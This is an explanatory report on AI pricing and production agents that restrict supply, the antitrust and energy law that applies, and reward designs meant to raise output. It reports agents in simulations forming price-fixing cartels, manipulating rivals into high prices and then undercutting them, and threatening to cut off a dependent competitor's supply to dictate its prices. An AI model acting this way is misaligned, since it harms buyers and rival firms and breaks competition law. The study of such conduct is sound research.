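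In mixed markets, Gemini tended to charge the highest prices and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly and took its customers. Similarly, in the five-firm production experiment, the small firm that expanded gained most from the others' restraint. Mixing models had no significant effect on average, although sellers in markets with one of each model captured almost none of the extra profit.

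### Would anyone retaliate?

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) apply the forced-deviation test that the GPT-4 experiments lack. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and future random numbers, and force one agent in the copy to deviate for one period. For example, if both sellers were charging 1.81, one might have to charge 1.63. Apart from some noise from the models, any difference in what the rival does next is a response to the cut.

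Even a seller interested only in current profit would follow a rival's price cut part of the way, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response as evidence of punishment. Of the nine prompted pricing agents they tested, only GPT-5.2 clearly responded more strongly than that. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, while a seller maximizing current profit would have followed about 37 per cent of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

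Tran and Yu also multiplied all the money amounts in the market by ten. This only changes the units, so a seller that understood the market would multiply its prices by ten too. But in one set of tests, six of seven agents shifted their prices relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, apparently because they had been relying partly on the size of the numbers.

In the closest test to a choice of output, language models acted as traders who knew an asset's true value and chose how much of it to trade. Larger orders moved the price against them, so two traders could earn more by each trading a quarter less than in equilibrium. No model punished a rival for trading more unless the prompt told it to. Several models barely changed their orders when the market could absorb more trading, so the same pair looked competitive in one market but traded less than a cartel would in another.

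Deshpande and Jacobson's agents could have been following a similar fixed rule. Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4 or production decisions, but their method would be easy to apply to both. A researcher could copy a market in which both firms make 75 units, force one to make 137, and see whether the other makes more too.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which is unusual. One model was trained against a rival that copied its last price, and learned to charge a high price. Another was trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, and learned to match the cuts. When each model faced a copy of itself, both pairs charged about the same price and earned about 1.5 times the equilibrium profit. The first pair did not respond to a 10 per cent price cut, so cutting was profitable, while the second pair matched the cut and made it unprofitable, although this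 happened in only four of nine training runs.

### What the agents write about supply

Language models sometimes write down the reasoning for withholding supply in their notes. One GPT-4.1 agent in Lin and colleagues' experiment wrote that market power had allowed "profit maximization through supply restraint". Another wrote that it planned to watch for "sudden retaliation" by its competitor. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent raised the possibility that its rival was trying to divide the market, and one that had stopped making a product considered making it again.

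These notes show that the models could describe the strategy, but not that the description guided their choices. The agent that expressed worry about retaliation also wrote that raising its output had not affected the price. In this market, that could happen only if its rival cut output by the same amount at the same time.

Larger samples give more reason for caution in interpreting the agents' notes. Lee found some form of "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of the notes by Claude and Gemini, and "collude" or "collusion" in more than a fifth. But after the first 30 periods, these models cut their prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. The Gemini agents stuck at 3.00 described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though they would have earned more by competing.

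Tran and Yu found a similar gap. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate. Models with downloadable weights mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses, but none retaliated. An auditor who finds "supply restraint" in an agent's notes has good reason to test the agent, but would still need to see how it behaves when its rivals or demand change.

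### Business simulations with newer models

The company Andon Labs tests models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, where they buy stock, set prices and email suppliers and competitors. In one competitive version, Andon Labs told the agents in the prompt that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year and that the others would be shut down.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came closest to withholding supply under these conditions. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work, reports that the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off that customer's supply in order to dictate its prices. This differs from a monopolist's ordinary restriction of output because the model used the threat to control another seller's price.

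A later model, Claude Fable 5, had a similar plan. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model saw a chance to lock a competitor into a relationship "where I control the supply chain", which would let it dictate the competitor's pricing. This is evidence that Fable 5 planned to gain the power to withhold supply, but it doesn't show that the model cut supply. Andon Labs separately reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

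Price fixing is much more common in these reports than refusal to supply. In a mid-2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". Without direct communication, they still matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. Anthropic reports no quantities for this game, so it is unclear how much the higher prices reduced sales.

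## Whether the law forbids a seller to restrict its own output

In the United States, a monopolist that makes 40 units instead of the competitive 80 usually breaks no law, but two competitors who agree to make 20 each can go to prison, even though the price, the output and the loss to society are the same. European competition law has stricter rules for single firms, but authorities have seldom used them against a company merely for selling too little. Energy law goes further, and in the European Union it can apply to a company that keeps one working power plant off the market.

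### Agreement and monopoly in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a violation requires at least two parties. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices, and hold it illegal without asking whether the resulting price was reasonable.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers single firms and makes it illegal to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" a market. The US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* explains that a firm commits the offence of monopolization only if it has monopoly power and acquired or kept that power by improper means. Merely having or exercising the power is not an offence. The department withdrew the 2008 report in 2009, but on this point it summarizes Supreme Court decisions that still stand.

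Selling less in order to charge more is a way of using a monopoly, but it does little to protect one, since high prices tend to attract competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about whether Verizon had to give rival telephone companies proper access to its network, the Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is "not only not unlawful" but an important element of the free-market system, as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *Antitrust Update* (2004).

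Even deceiving a regulator may not turn high prices into an antitrust offence. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), a telephone company had allegedly overcharged customers by misleading its regulator. The Department of Justice notes that the Court attributed the harm to the company's lawful market power combined with the deception, not to any loss of competition. A monopolist that falsely reported a broken power plant could make the same argument under the Sherman Act, though it would probably be breaking other rules.

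The Act also does not cover sellers that have market power but no monopoly, such as the two Cournot competitors that together make 53.3 units instead of 80. If they learn to produce a combined 40, they may still be acting legally, because the Supreme Court in *Brooke Group* (1993) described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful.

Refusing to supply a competitor carries more legal risk. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court ruled against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas because it stopped offering a joint ski pass with the owner of the fourth. The Court later called this case close to the outer limit of Section 2. The vending-machine agent's threat to cut off a dependent competitor to dictate that competitor's prices was closer to this kind of case than to ordinary withholding. If the competitor had given in, the resulting agreement on prices might also have violated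 Section 1.

### Why courts leave a monopolist's output alone

One reason is that the prospect of monopoly profit encourages investment. Suppose the seller in the running example first had to spend 1,200 developing the goods. If it may restrict output to 40 units, it earns 1,600, recovers its investment, and leaves buyers with goods worth 800 more to them than they paid. If the law makes it sell 80 units at cost, it loses the whole 1,200, so a seller that expected this would not develop the goods.

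The argument is much weaker when the seller did nothing to earn its power. For example, a generating company may become pivotal for an afternoon because a competitor's plant is closed for repairs. It's hard to see what useful investment the law would discourage by stopping the company from exploiting that.

Critics of *Trinko* also doubt that monopoly does much for innovation. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, objects that the Court adopted its favourable view of monopoly before any evidence had been gathered. It contrasts that view with a 1945 ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa, which held that unchallenged economic power deadens initiative. But even the Alcoa ruling didn't make it illegal for a lawful monopolist to sell too little.

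The other main reason is that courts would struggle to administer a ban on withholding. In *Trinko*, the Court feared that forcing a company to share its network would turn judges into central planners, and this ban would raise the same problem. A judge who ordered the seller to make 80 units would need to know the demand curve and the seller's costs, and would have to revise the order whenever either changed.

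A narrower ban on leaving finished goods unsold would be easier to enforce, but a seller could avoid it by producing less. The seller with 80 units in its warehouse offers 50 of them at a price of 50. If a court ordered it to sell all 80, it could produce only 40 next time and charge 60. The ban would prevent the waste of finished goods, but future buyers would pay more than they do now.

Together, these arguments make a fairly strong case against a general ban. They are less persuasive in markets like wholesale electricity, where the product is standardized, a regulator already knows most sellers' costs, and a few hours of withholding can do great damage before any competitor can build a plant.

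### Europe's ban on limiting production

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also separates coordination from unilateral conduct. Article 101 covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Article 102 forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and Article 102(b) lists "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers" as an example of abuse.

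Read literally, that wording covers a monopolist that makes 40 units instead of 80. The Court of Justice has also long treated abuse as an objective concept, so an authority need not prove intent to harm consumers. But it must show that the company is dominant and that its conduct was abusive, and neither is easy to prove if the company has only sold less than an economist thinks it should.

The E.ON case came closest to testing the rule on electricity. The European Commission (2008) was concerned that E.ON, a large German energy company, might have withdrawn available generating capacity from the wholesale market to raise prices, and might have deterred new investors in power plants. It treated E.ON as one of several companies that were dominant together, not as a sole monopolist.

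E.ON settled by offering to sell about 5,000 MW of generating capacity and its extra-high-voltage network. The Commission made these commitments legally binding in November 2008, without deciding that E.ON had broken the law. The case shows that European officials were willing to pursue withholding under Article 102, but it didn't establish what they would have had to prove.

The remedy avoided the central-planning problem because the Commission didn't have to decide how much E.ON should generate each hour. Selling plants reduced what E.ON could gain from withholding, since it would have fewer plants earning the higher price.

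### KeySpan and the contract that rewarded withholding

An agreement can make withholding profitable even if it contains no promise to withhold. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, a rival always sells 30 units, and selling costs nothing because the plants already exist. The larger seller does best by selling 35 units at a price of 35. It then signs a contract that pays it the market price minus 40 for each of its *rival's* 30 units. If the price is below 40, the seller pays the difference instead.

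| | Sells 35 units | Sells 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 35 | 50 |
| Income from its own sales | 1,225 | 1,000 |
| Income from the contract | −150 | 300 |
| Total | 1,075 | 1,300 |

The contract makes 20 units the seller's most profitable quantity. Cutting sales to that level earns the seller 225, whereas it would cost the seller 225 without the contract.

The US Justice Department alleged something very similar in *United States v. KeySpan* (2010). KeySpan was the largest seller of generating capacity in New York City, where suppliers are paid for having plants available as well as for the power they produce. New plants were about to push the capacity price down. In 2006, KeySpan signed a financial contract with the bank Morgan Stanley covering 1,800 MW, roughly the capacity of its largest competitor, Astoria. KeySpan would receive the difference when the capacity price was above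 $7.57 per kilowatt a month and pay the difference when it was below. Morgan Stanley signed an offsetting contract with Astoria.

Each extra dollar on the price of capacity was worth $1.8 million a month to KeySpan, on top of what it earned from its own plants. According to the Justice Department, KeySpan kept offering its capacity at the highest price allowed, although much of it went unsold. The department sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and KeySpan settled for $12 million.

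Federal energy regulators had already examined the bidding in New York's capacity market, and in 2008 their enforcement staff reported finding no market manipulation. The penalty resulted from the contract behind the bidding, not from the bidding alone.

A learning agent would make such contracts harder to notice. If its reward were the company's total income, including payments from the contract, it could learn to sell 20 units without any information about the rival or the purpose of the deal. An investigator who examined only the agent would find an ordinary profit maximizer, because the evidence of wrongdoing would be in the contract, which people signed.

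### Energy law reaches further

REMIT, the EU's 2011 regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency, prohibits any company, dominant or not, from fixing an energy price at an artificial level. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* extended its definition of manipulation from trades and orders to "any other behaviour" with the same effect. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, gives physical withholding as an example, since a company that doesn't offer its capacity at any price may never place an order.

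ACER calls a price artificial if it differs, however slightly or briefly, from the one that fair competition between supply and demand would have produced. Taken alone, this definition would cover almost every seller with market power, including two Cournot competitors that never communicate.

Regulators apply REMIT more narrowly. It doesn't forbid high prices, and whether withholding breaks it depends on the circumstances, such as whether the company could influence the price and whether it had a technical, regulatory or economic reason to hold back. Such reasons include a real breakdown and an honest expectation of a better price later. The boundary is uncertain, and ACER's guidance doesn't bind the courts.

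American energy law focuses on deception. Congress banned manipulation of wholesale electricity markets in 2005, after the Californian power crisis. FERC, the federal energy regulator, applies the ban through a rule that covers only intentional or reckless fraud or deceit. A company therefore has a good defence if it openly asks a high price within the market's rules, but not if it invents a breakdown.

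A separate FERC rule requires sellers allowed to charge market prices to give accurate information to regulators and grid operators. A seller can break the rule without intending to, but it has a defence if it took due care to prevent false statements. For a company whose software reports whether its plants are available, this rule may matter more than the ban on manipulation.

### When no person chose to restrict

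If a company trains an agent to maximize profit and the agent learns to keep a working plant idle on hot afternoons, the company can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, even if no employee suggested this or knows about it. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a company is responsible for a pricing algorithm under its control.

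That makes the agent's conduct the company's conduct. It doesn't supply an intention, and the laws differ in whether they require one.

| Law | Can it reach one firm restricting alone? | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | No | It requires an agreement |
| Sherman Act, Section 2 | Only if the firm improperly gains or protects a monopoly | Yes, for an attempt |
| EU treaty, Article 101 | No | It requires coordination |
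| EU treaty, Article 102 | Yes, if the firm is dominant | No |
| REMIT's ban on artificial prices | Yes, in wholesale energy | Only for an attempt |
| US ban on energy-market manipulation | Yes, if there is fraud or deceit | Yes, or recklessness |
| US rule on accurate energy information | Yes, if a report is false | No, but due care is a defence |

ACER illustrates the European approach with a malfunctioning algorithm. In the last minute of trading for one hour's electricity, the algorithm places 39 orders to buy at €70 per MWh, and the closing price is €70 instead of €40. The company reports the error and loses money on the trades. ACER still classifies this as manipulation because the orders set the price at an artificial level. A company whose agent profitably withheld supply is unlikely to be treated more leniently just because nobody planned the withholding.

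Intent matters when an attempt at market manipulation fails. ACER says regulators may look for it in messages, trading plans, and an algorithm's design instructions or code. This works when somebody wrote a program to place deceptive orders. But a learning agent's code may contain only a general training method and a reward for profit, and would look the same whether or not the agent had learned to withhold supply.

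Deploying an agent that seeks profit is probably not enough to show intent, since almost every company seeks profit. The case for intent becomes much stronger if the company tests the agent, finds that it idles the plant only when this raises the price, and keeps using it, because people have then chosen to continue the restriction. In the United States, ignoring obvious warning signs might also count as recklessness.

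A rule that depends on what a company knows can discourage it from finding out what its agents do. The EU's 2024 amendments to REMIT partly address this. Under the new Article 5a, a company that uses algorithms to trade energy must test and monitor them fully, and have controls to ensure that they comply with REMIT. It must notify its national regulator and ACER that it trades this way, and keep records for five years. The regulator may demand a description of the company's trading strategies, the limits on the system, the controls and the tests.

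A seller that buys its software from an outside vendor still has these duties. *Market Surveillance Newsletter December 2024* (2024), from the European power exchange Nord Pool, lists vendors' algorithms among those the rules cover.

If a regulator shows that the agent fixed an artificial price, ACER says the suspected company has to prove that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. The fact that the agent was trained to maximize profit would explain why the plant stood idle, but wouldn't justify it. The company would need to have kept something like a maintenance record or a forecast showing that waiting was worthwhile.

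Regulators have had few chances to test these principles on software. *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, the law firm Bird & Bird's guide to the 2024 changes, says that all the cases over erroneous orders up to then appeared to involve human traders. It is therefore uncertain how a court would treat a restriction that an agent learned by itself.

Agents that restrict output together raise a different problem. *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) explains that European law generally lets a company adapt intelligently to its competitors' observed conduct, and that a company can't be held liable for a market outcome in itself. If two Q-learners settle on 40 units without communicating, there may therefore be no breach of Article 101. If two language models exchange messages and agree on quantities, the evidence of coordination is much stronger, but a court would still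 have to decide whether an agreement between programs counts as one between their owners.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent American laws on pricing software deal with coordination between companies. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into following the algorithm's recommendations. The law covers output and availability as well as price, so it could apply to competitors who used common software to create a shortage. It doesn't cover an algorithm that only one company uses.

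New York's law on rental software, in force since December 2025, targets programs that combine information from several landlords and recommend rents, lease terms or ideal occupancy levels. Like the RealPage settlement, it is not aimed mainly at a landlord whose program learns only from that landlord's own records.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. The guests who sued had not shown that the hotels shared confidential information through it or had agreed to follow its recommendations. If separate companies may sometimes lawfully use the same program, Section 1 of the Sherman Act is even less useful against a company that uses its own.

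Of these laws, REMIT still applies most clearly to a seller that restricts output on its own. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice Report* (April 2026) notes that many companies have asked for more guidance and a common approach to compliance. Outside energy, a company with a lawful monopoly still faces little risk under American antitrust law if its agent learns to sell less.

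## Changing what the agent is told to maximise

In most markets, a lone seller can legally make 40 units even when it could make 80 and sell them at a price that covers its cost. An agent rewarded for profit holds back output in this way because its reward leaves out what buyers lose. A designer could include buyers' losses in the reward, or require the agent to meet a target that rules out low output.

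### Giving buyers some weight

In the running example, the price is 100 minus quantity and each unit costs 20, so a monopolist that sells Q units earns (80 − Q) × Q. Consumer surplus, the buyers' gain, is Q²/2. Suppose the agent's reward is

profit + w × consumer surplus = (80 − Q) × Q + w × Q²/2,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Selling a little more changes the reward at a rate of 80 − 2Q + wQ. The agent does best where this reaches zero, which gives

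Q = 80 / (2 − w).

| Weight on consumer surplus | Units sold | Price | Profit | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 1,596 | 718 |
| 0.5 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 356 |
| 0.9 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 529 | 26 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A small weight reduces society's loss by far more than it reduces the owner's profit. At 0.1, the owner gives up about 4 in profit and society's loss shrinks by 82. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 lowers the owner's profit by another 529, while society gains only 26.

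To calculate this reward, the designer has to know how much buyers would have paid, which sales records don't directly show. One more unit raises consumer surplus by roughly the fall in price times the number of units already sold, so the designer needs only the slope of demand over the range of quantities the agent tries, not the whole demand curve. Mistakes about the slope change how much the agent sells. With w set at 1, a designer who thinks the price falls half as fast as it really does gets 53.3 units instead of 80. One who overestimates the slope by a tenth gets 88.9 units, sold at 11.1 each, well below cost.

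A weight of exactly 1 avoids this problem. When the price falls, the seller loses on its existing sales exactly what its buyers gain, so the two cancel. The agent then follows the price taker's rule of selling another unit whenever the price exceeds its cost, which doesn't require knowing the slope. Training on recorded prices that don't react to the agent's sales produces the same rule, usually by accident.

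If 80 finished units are already in the warehouse, production cost no longer affects the agent's choice, and it sells 100 / (2 − w) units, up to the 80 it has. A weight of 0.75 is enough to make it sell all 80.

Consumer surplus is harder to calculate when products differ in quality, and a marketplace may not have the quality data it needs. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to choose which sellers an online marketplace promotes. A reward based on prices and the number of sellers on display also worked as a substitute for consumer surplus.

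### Why competing owners may want more than profit

An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by giving its agent a different goal. The economist John Vickers showed this in 1985 for owners who hire managers, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed the idea in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). An agent that values revenue as well as profit produces more than one that values only profit. A rival that expects this cuts its own output, which raises the owner's profit.

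Suppose two owners can each reward their own agent for revenue minus some fraction of cost. If each unit costs 20, an agent whose reward subtracts only a fifth of the cost behaves as if each unit cost 4.

| Agents' objectives | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 26.7 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 711 | 711 |
| A counts a fifth of cost, B maximizes profit | 37.3 | 21.3 | 41.3 | 796 | 455 |
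| Both count a fifth of cost | 32 | 32 | 36 | 512 | 512 |

The fraction of one fifth comes from working backwards. If B's agent treats the unit cost as k, its best response to A's output q is (100 − k − q)/2. Owner A's true profit is then q × (30 + k/2 − q/2), which is highest at q = 30 + k/2. When both agents treat the cost as k, each produces (100 − k)/3. These two outputs are equal only when k = 4. Each firm then makes 32 units, and neither owner can gain by changing its instructions.

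Both owners earn less than if they had stuck to profit, and buyers get 64 units instead of 53.3, as much as four profit-maximising sellers would supply. A revenue objective can therefore lead to more supply than a profit objective, and competing owners may choose to give revenue some weight without any regulator asking them to.

The effect depends on the rival knowing about the objective and believing that it will last. If B makes 32 units, A would earn most by secretly switching its agent to make 24, which raises A's profit from 512 to 576. Owners who can rewrite an agent's reward overnight may find it hard to convince rivals that the objective will last. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners choose objectives closer to profit when they are uncertain about costs, and further from it when the firms' costs tend to move together.

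Sklivas (1987) found that delegation moves sellers towards the competitive outcome when they compete in quantities, but towards the collusive outcome when they compete in prices. An owner of pricing software may therefore want its agent to give sales less weight than a profit maximizer would. Evidence from human managers is weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind on executives' pay and did not confirm its predictions.

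An owner can get the same effect without changing the objective by telling a profit-maximizing agent that units cost 4. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) cites a similar result, that people who use automated bidders in auctions can gain by misreporting to their own bidder how much they value the goods. The paper itself treats an algorithm's learning speed as a strategic choice by its owner.

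Rewarding an agent for beating its rival has a stronger effect. If each agent maximizes its own profit minus the other's, each produces 40 units whatever the other does, so total output is 80 and the price falls to cost. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar finding by Han that learners more averse to falling behind their rivals tended towards competitive prices, while more tolerant ones tended towards higher prices. However, the owners earn no profit when the price falls to cost, and the approach doesn't apply to a monopolist, which has no rival.

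### Targets, penalties and floors

Companies more often give software a target than a welfare formula. Whether a sales target works depends on what it counts. A seller can reach a revenue target of 2,400 by selling 60 units at a price of 40 or 40 units at a price of 60. An agent that also gives weight to profit will choose 40 units, the same number it would have sold with no target. A higher target helps only a little. Revenue peaks at 2,500, when the seller makes 50 units, so no achievable revenue target can force it to make more.

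A target of 60 units forces the agent to sell 60 units, but it doesn't ensure that buyers get more of what they want. The agent could sell to an affiliated company that stores the goods, persuade customers to order next month's supply early, or put less in each package.

Service-level targets usually specify the share of orders that a seller fills from stock, which discourages a shop from running out. But a seller that charges 60 can get a perfect score by filling all 40 orders it receives, because the 40 buyers driven away by the price never placed an order. A power plant offered at a price that nobody will pay can likewise count as fully available. To detect this kind of withholding, the designer would have to measure service at a reference price near cost and estimate how many people would have bought at that price.

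A penalty for unsold stock targets the most wasteful form of withholding. If the seller has 80 finished units and pays s for each one left over, it sells 50 + s/2 of them, so a penalty of 60 makes it sell all 80. An agent that also controls production can avoid the charge by making only 40 units and selling them all. If the penalty counts only the stock in the warehouse at the end of the month, the agent can also avoid it by destroying the surplus. The penalty also discourages the spare stock that a careful seller keeps for an unexpected rush.

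Hard output floors are more difficult to evade, because the agent has to produce the stated amount whatever the price. With a floor of 70, the monopolist makes 70 units, sells them at 30 each and earns a profit of 700. But the floor is hard to keep up to date. If demand grows until the price is 140 minus quantity, the competitive output rises to 120, and a floor of 70 lets the monopolist withhold a great deal. If demand shrinks until the price is 80 minus quantity, the same floor forces the monopolist to sell units for 10 each when they cost 20 each to make.

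The agent can also choose when to meet the floor. Suppose the price of electricity is 60 − q at night and 140 − q in the evening, where q is the number of units sold in that period, and each unit costs 20 to produce. Without a floor, a monopolist sells 20 units at night and 60 in the evening. With a floor of 100 units a day, it sells 30 and 70. Buyers would get more value from the same 100 units if it sold 10 at night and 90 in the evening, but the agent keeps the evening price high by meeting more of its quota at night. Hourly floors would prevent this, but they require getting many more numbers right. Any floor for a power plant also needs an exception for breakdowns, which gives the owner an incentive to report false ones.

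### Written instructions and changed payoffs

Telling a language model not to restrict supply is easier than the other changes in this section because it doesn't require a demand curve. It may help if the model would otherwise have drifted into low output without considering buyers. But a model can follow the wording of the instruction and still restrict supply, by calling unsold goods a prudent reserve or describing a high price as a sign of quality.

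*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with enforced ones in Lin and colleagues' market with two firms and two products. In one version, the prompt contained a constitution that forbade collusion and dividing the market. In another, a program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, fines and suspensions, with credits for returning to good behaviour. Matching and mixed pairs of newer models completed 90 runs under each set of rules.

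The written constitution brought no reliable improvement. Enforcement cut severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. The agents also received a notice each round describing their status and the penalties, so the experiment changed what they knew as well as what they earned.

These figures measure how far the firms divided the market, not how much they produced. The score depends on each firm's share of each product and on how evenly it splits its output between the two products, so it would stay the same if both firms halved their production of everything. The results are therefore good evidence that penalties stopped firms from specializing, but weaker evidence that buyers got more goods.

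*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 periods. One version warned the agents in their prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. Another reduced their profits by a penalty that grew with past overcharging, without telling them why their profits were lower. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) used the same market in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, but retrained the model. They worked out how a purely self-interested player and a "moral" one would act in simple economic games, and trained copies of GPT-4o on the answers.

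| Both sellers | Average price | Implied sales, as a share of equilibrium sales |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no intervention | 1.73 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, penalty on profits | 1.51 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 1.84 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, trained on self-interest | 1.73 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, trained on "moral" choices | 1.64 | 95% |

*The equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Implied sales come from putting the average price into the demand formula.*

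The order is plausible, but the samples are small. Garra ran each version seven times, and Lu and colleagues ran each pairing three times. These models are also well behind current ones.

For every row in the table, the prompt told agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability. A different prompt also asked for maximum profit but mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. It lowered the average price to 1.40 in Garra's experiment and 1.53 for the ordinary GPT-4o agents, a larger effect than the warning, the penalty or the retraining had. A designer who rewords a prompt without changing its stated objective may therefore change output considerably by accident.

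The "moral" training lowered prices, although its formula, taken literally, favours a cartel. The formula combines self-interest with the question of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. A seller in the running example who asked only that question about profits would make 20 units, since that is the most profitable quantity when two sellers always do the same thing. Lu and colleagues say that the lower prices fit a preference for behaviour that everyone could adopt, but that holds only if "everyone" includes the buyers. Training on plain self-interest also lowered prices, so part of the effect may come from making the model more responsive to payoffs.

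Shortening the agent's horizon is another way to change its objective. Keppo and colleagues found that prices varied steadily with the discount factor they gave their language models. A shorter horizon can weaken joint restriction, but a monopolist that considers only the current period still produces 40 units. A short horizon would also make an agent unfit to operate a battery, because that job depends on waiting for better prices.

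Garra's penalty has a similar limit. It is designed to bring the price to 1.47, the equilibrium when two sellers compete, although each unit costs only 1. If the price equalled cost, buyers would take about 5 per cent more than at 1.47. Calculating the penalty also requires knowing the equilibrium and monopoly prices, which means knowing the demand curve and the sellers' costs.

### Adding a seller that works for buyers

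If private owners won't change their agents, a government could run an agent of its own. In the running example, a public seller with the same cost of 20 and enough capacity would keep selling until the price fell to 20, which would solve the problem. A smaller public seller would raise total supply by less than the amount it sold. If it added 20 units to a monopolist's market, the monopolist would cut its output from 40 to 30, and total supply would rise by only 10.

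Experiments with learning agents have been discouraging. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early account of their battery simulations, Abada and Lambin added a player that aimed to maximize social surplus or minimize excess profits, but it did little to restrain the other Q-learners. Abada and Lambin had more success when each small generator had its own independent algorithm, or when a participant disciplined the others while they were still learning.

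The bachelor's thesis *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, 2023) tested a welfare-maximizing agent in a simplified power market and in Abada and Lambin's model. The agent didn't bring the hoped-for improvement in either. Limits on battery and output capacity also failed, while taxes or a scheme of rewards and punishments raised welfare. In Garra's experiment, by contrast, adding a third seller that picked prices at random around the old equilibrium pushed the two language models' prices below the new equilibrium. The effect probably came from the extra competition, since that seller had no concern for welfare.

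Telling a public seller to maximize welfare may not produce the most welfare, a finding that *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) attributes to Cai and colleagues. This can happen when costs rise with output. Suppose the price is still 100 minus quantity, but the cost of each firm's next unit equals the number it has already made. A welfare-maximizing public seller that takes its rival's output as given produces until price equals its own marginal cost. It makes 40 units, and its profit-seeking rival makes 20. If the public seller instead committed to about 36 units, the rival would expand to 21.4. Total output would be slightly lower, but the public seller would make fewer of its most expensive units, and welfare would rise by about 14.

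### Who would choose such an objective?

Few companies would tell a sales agent to maximize surplus if doing so eliminated their profit. *Sales Policies for a Virtual Assistant* (2020) considers a sales program that ranks and prices products for a customer. If the program maximizes total surplus, or consumer surplus alone, it prices every product at cost and the seller's expected profit is zero.

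A weight of one half might be easier to accept. It costs the monopolist 178 out of 1,600, which the owner may consider a fair price for keeping customers and regulators content. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the next owner can end it.

Owners can also adopt a generous objective and then undermine it by giving the agent false data. Suppose a monopolist announces that its agent maximizes total surplus, with w at 1, but falsely tells the agent that each unit costs 60. The agent sells until the price falls to 60, which happens at 40 units, and the owner collects the full monopoly profit. An auditor who read only the objective would approve it, so the cost figures need as much checking as the reward.

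Customers who own the seller have less reason to withhold supply from themselves. If every buyer belongs to a cooperative that returns its profits to members, the members do best when total surplus is highest, at 80 units. If members are a typical half of the buyers, they receive all the profit but only half of the consumer surplus. The share of buyers who are members acts as the weight w, so here w is one half and the cooperative does best by selling 53.3 units. A cooperative of *producers*, such as farmers who market a crop together, has no such reason for restraint and gains from scarcity like any other monopolist.

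*Community Energy Storage Management for Welfare Optimization Using a Markov Decision Process* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calculated how to run a battery for a community of households that both produce and use electricity. In its case studies, running the battery to maximize the community's welfare brought more benefit than running it to maximize profit. The calculation used forecasts of prices and of the supply curve's slope, which is similar to the slope a designer needs to weigh consumer surplus.

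A government that owns the seller can count every buyer. But at a price of 20 the seller covers only its production costs, so if it first spent 1,200 on development, taxpayers must pay that amount. To recover the 1,200 from sales, it can sell at most 60 units, at a price of 40, which corresponds to a weight of two thirds. A treasury that depends on the seller's profits may also prefer 40 units, for the same reason as a private owner.

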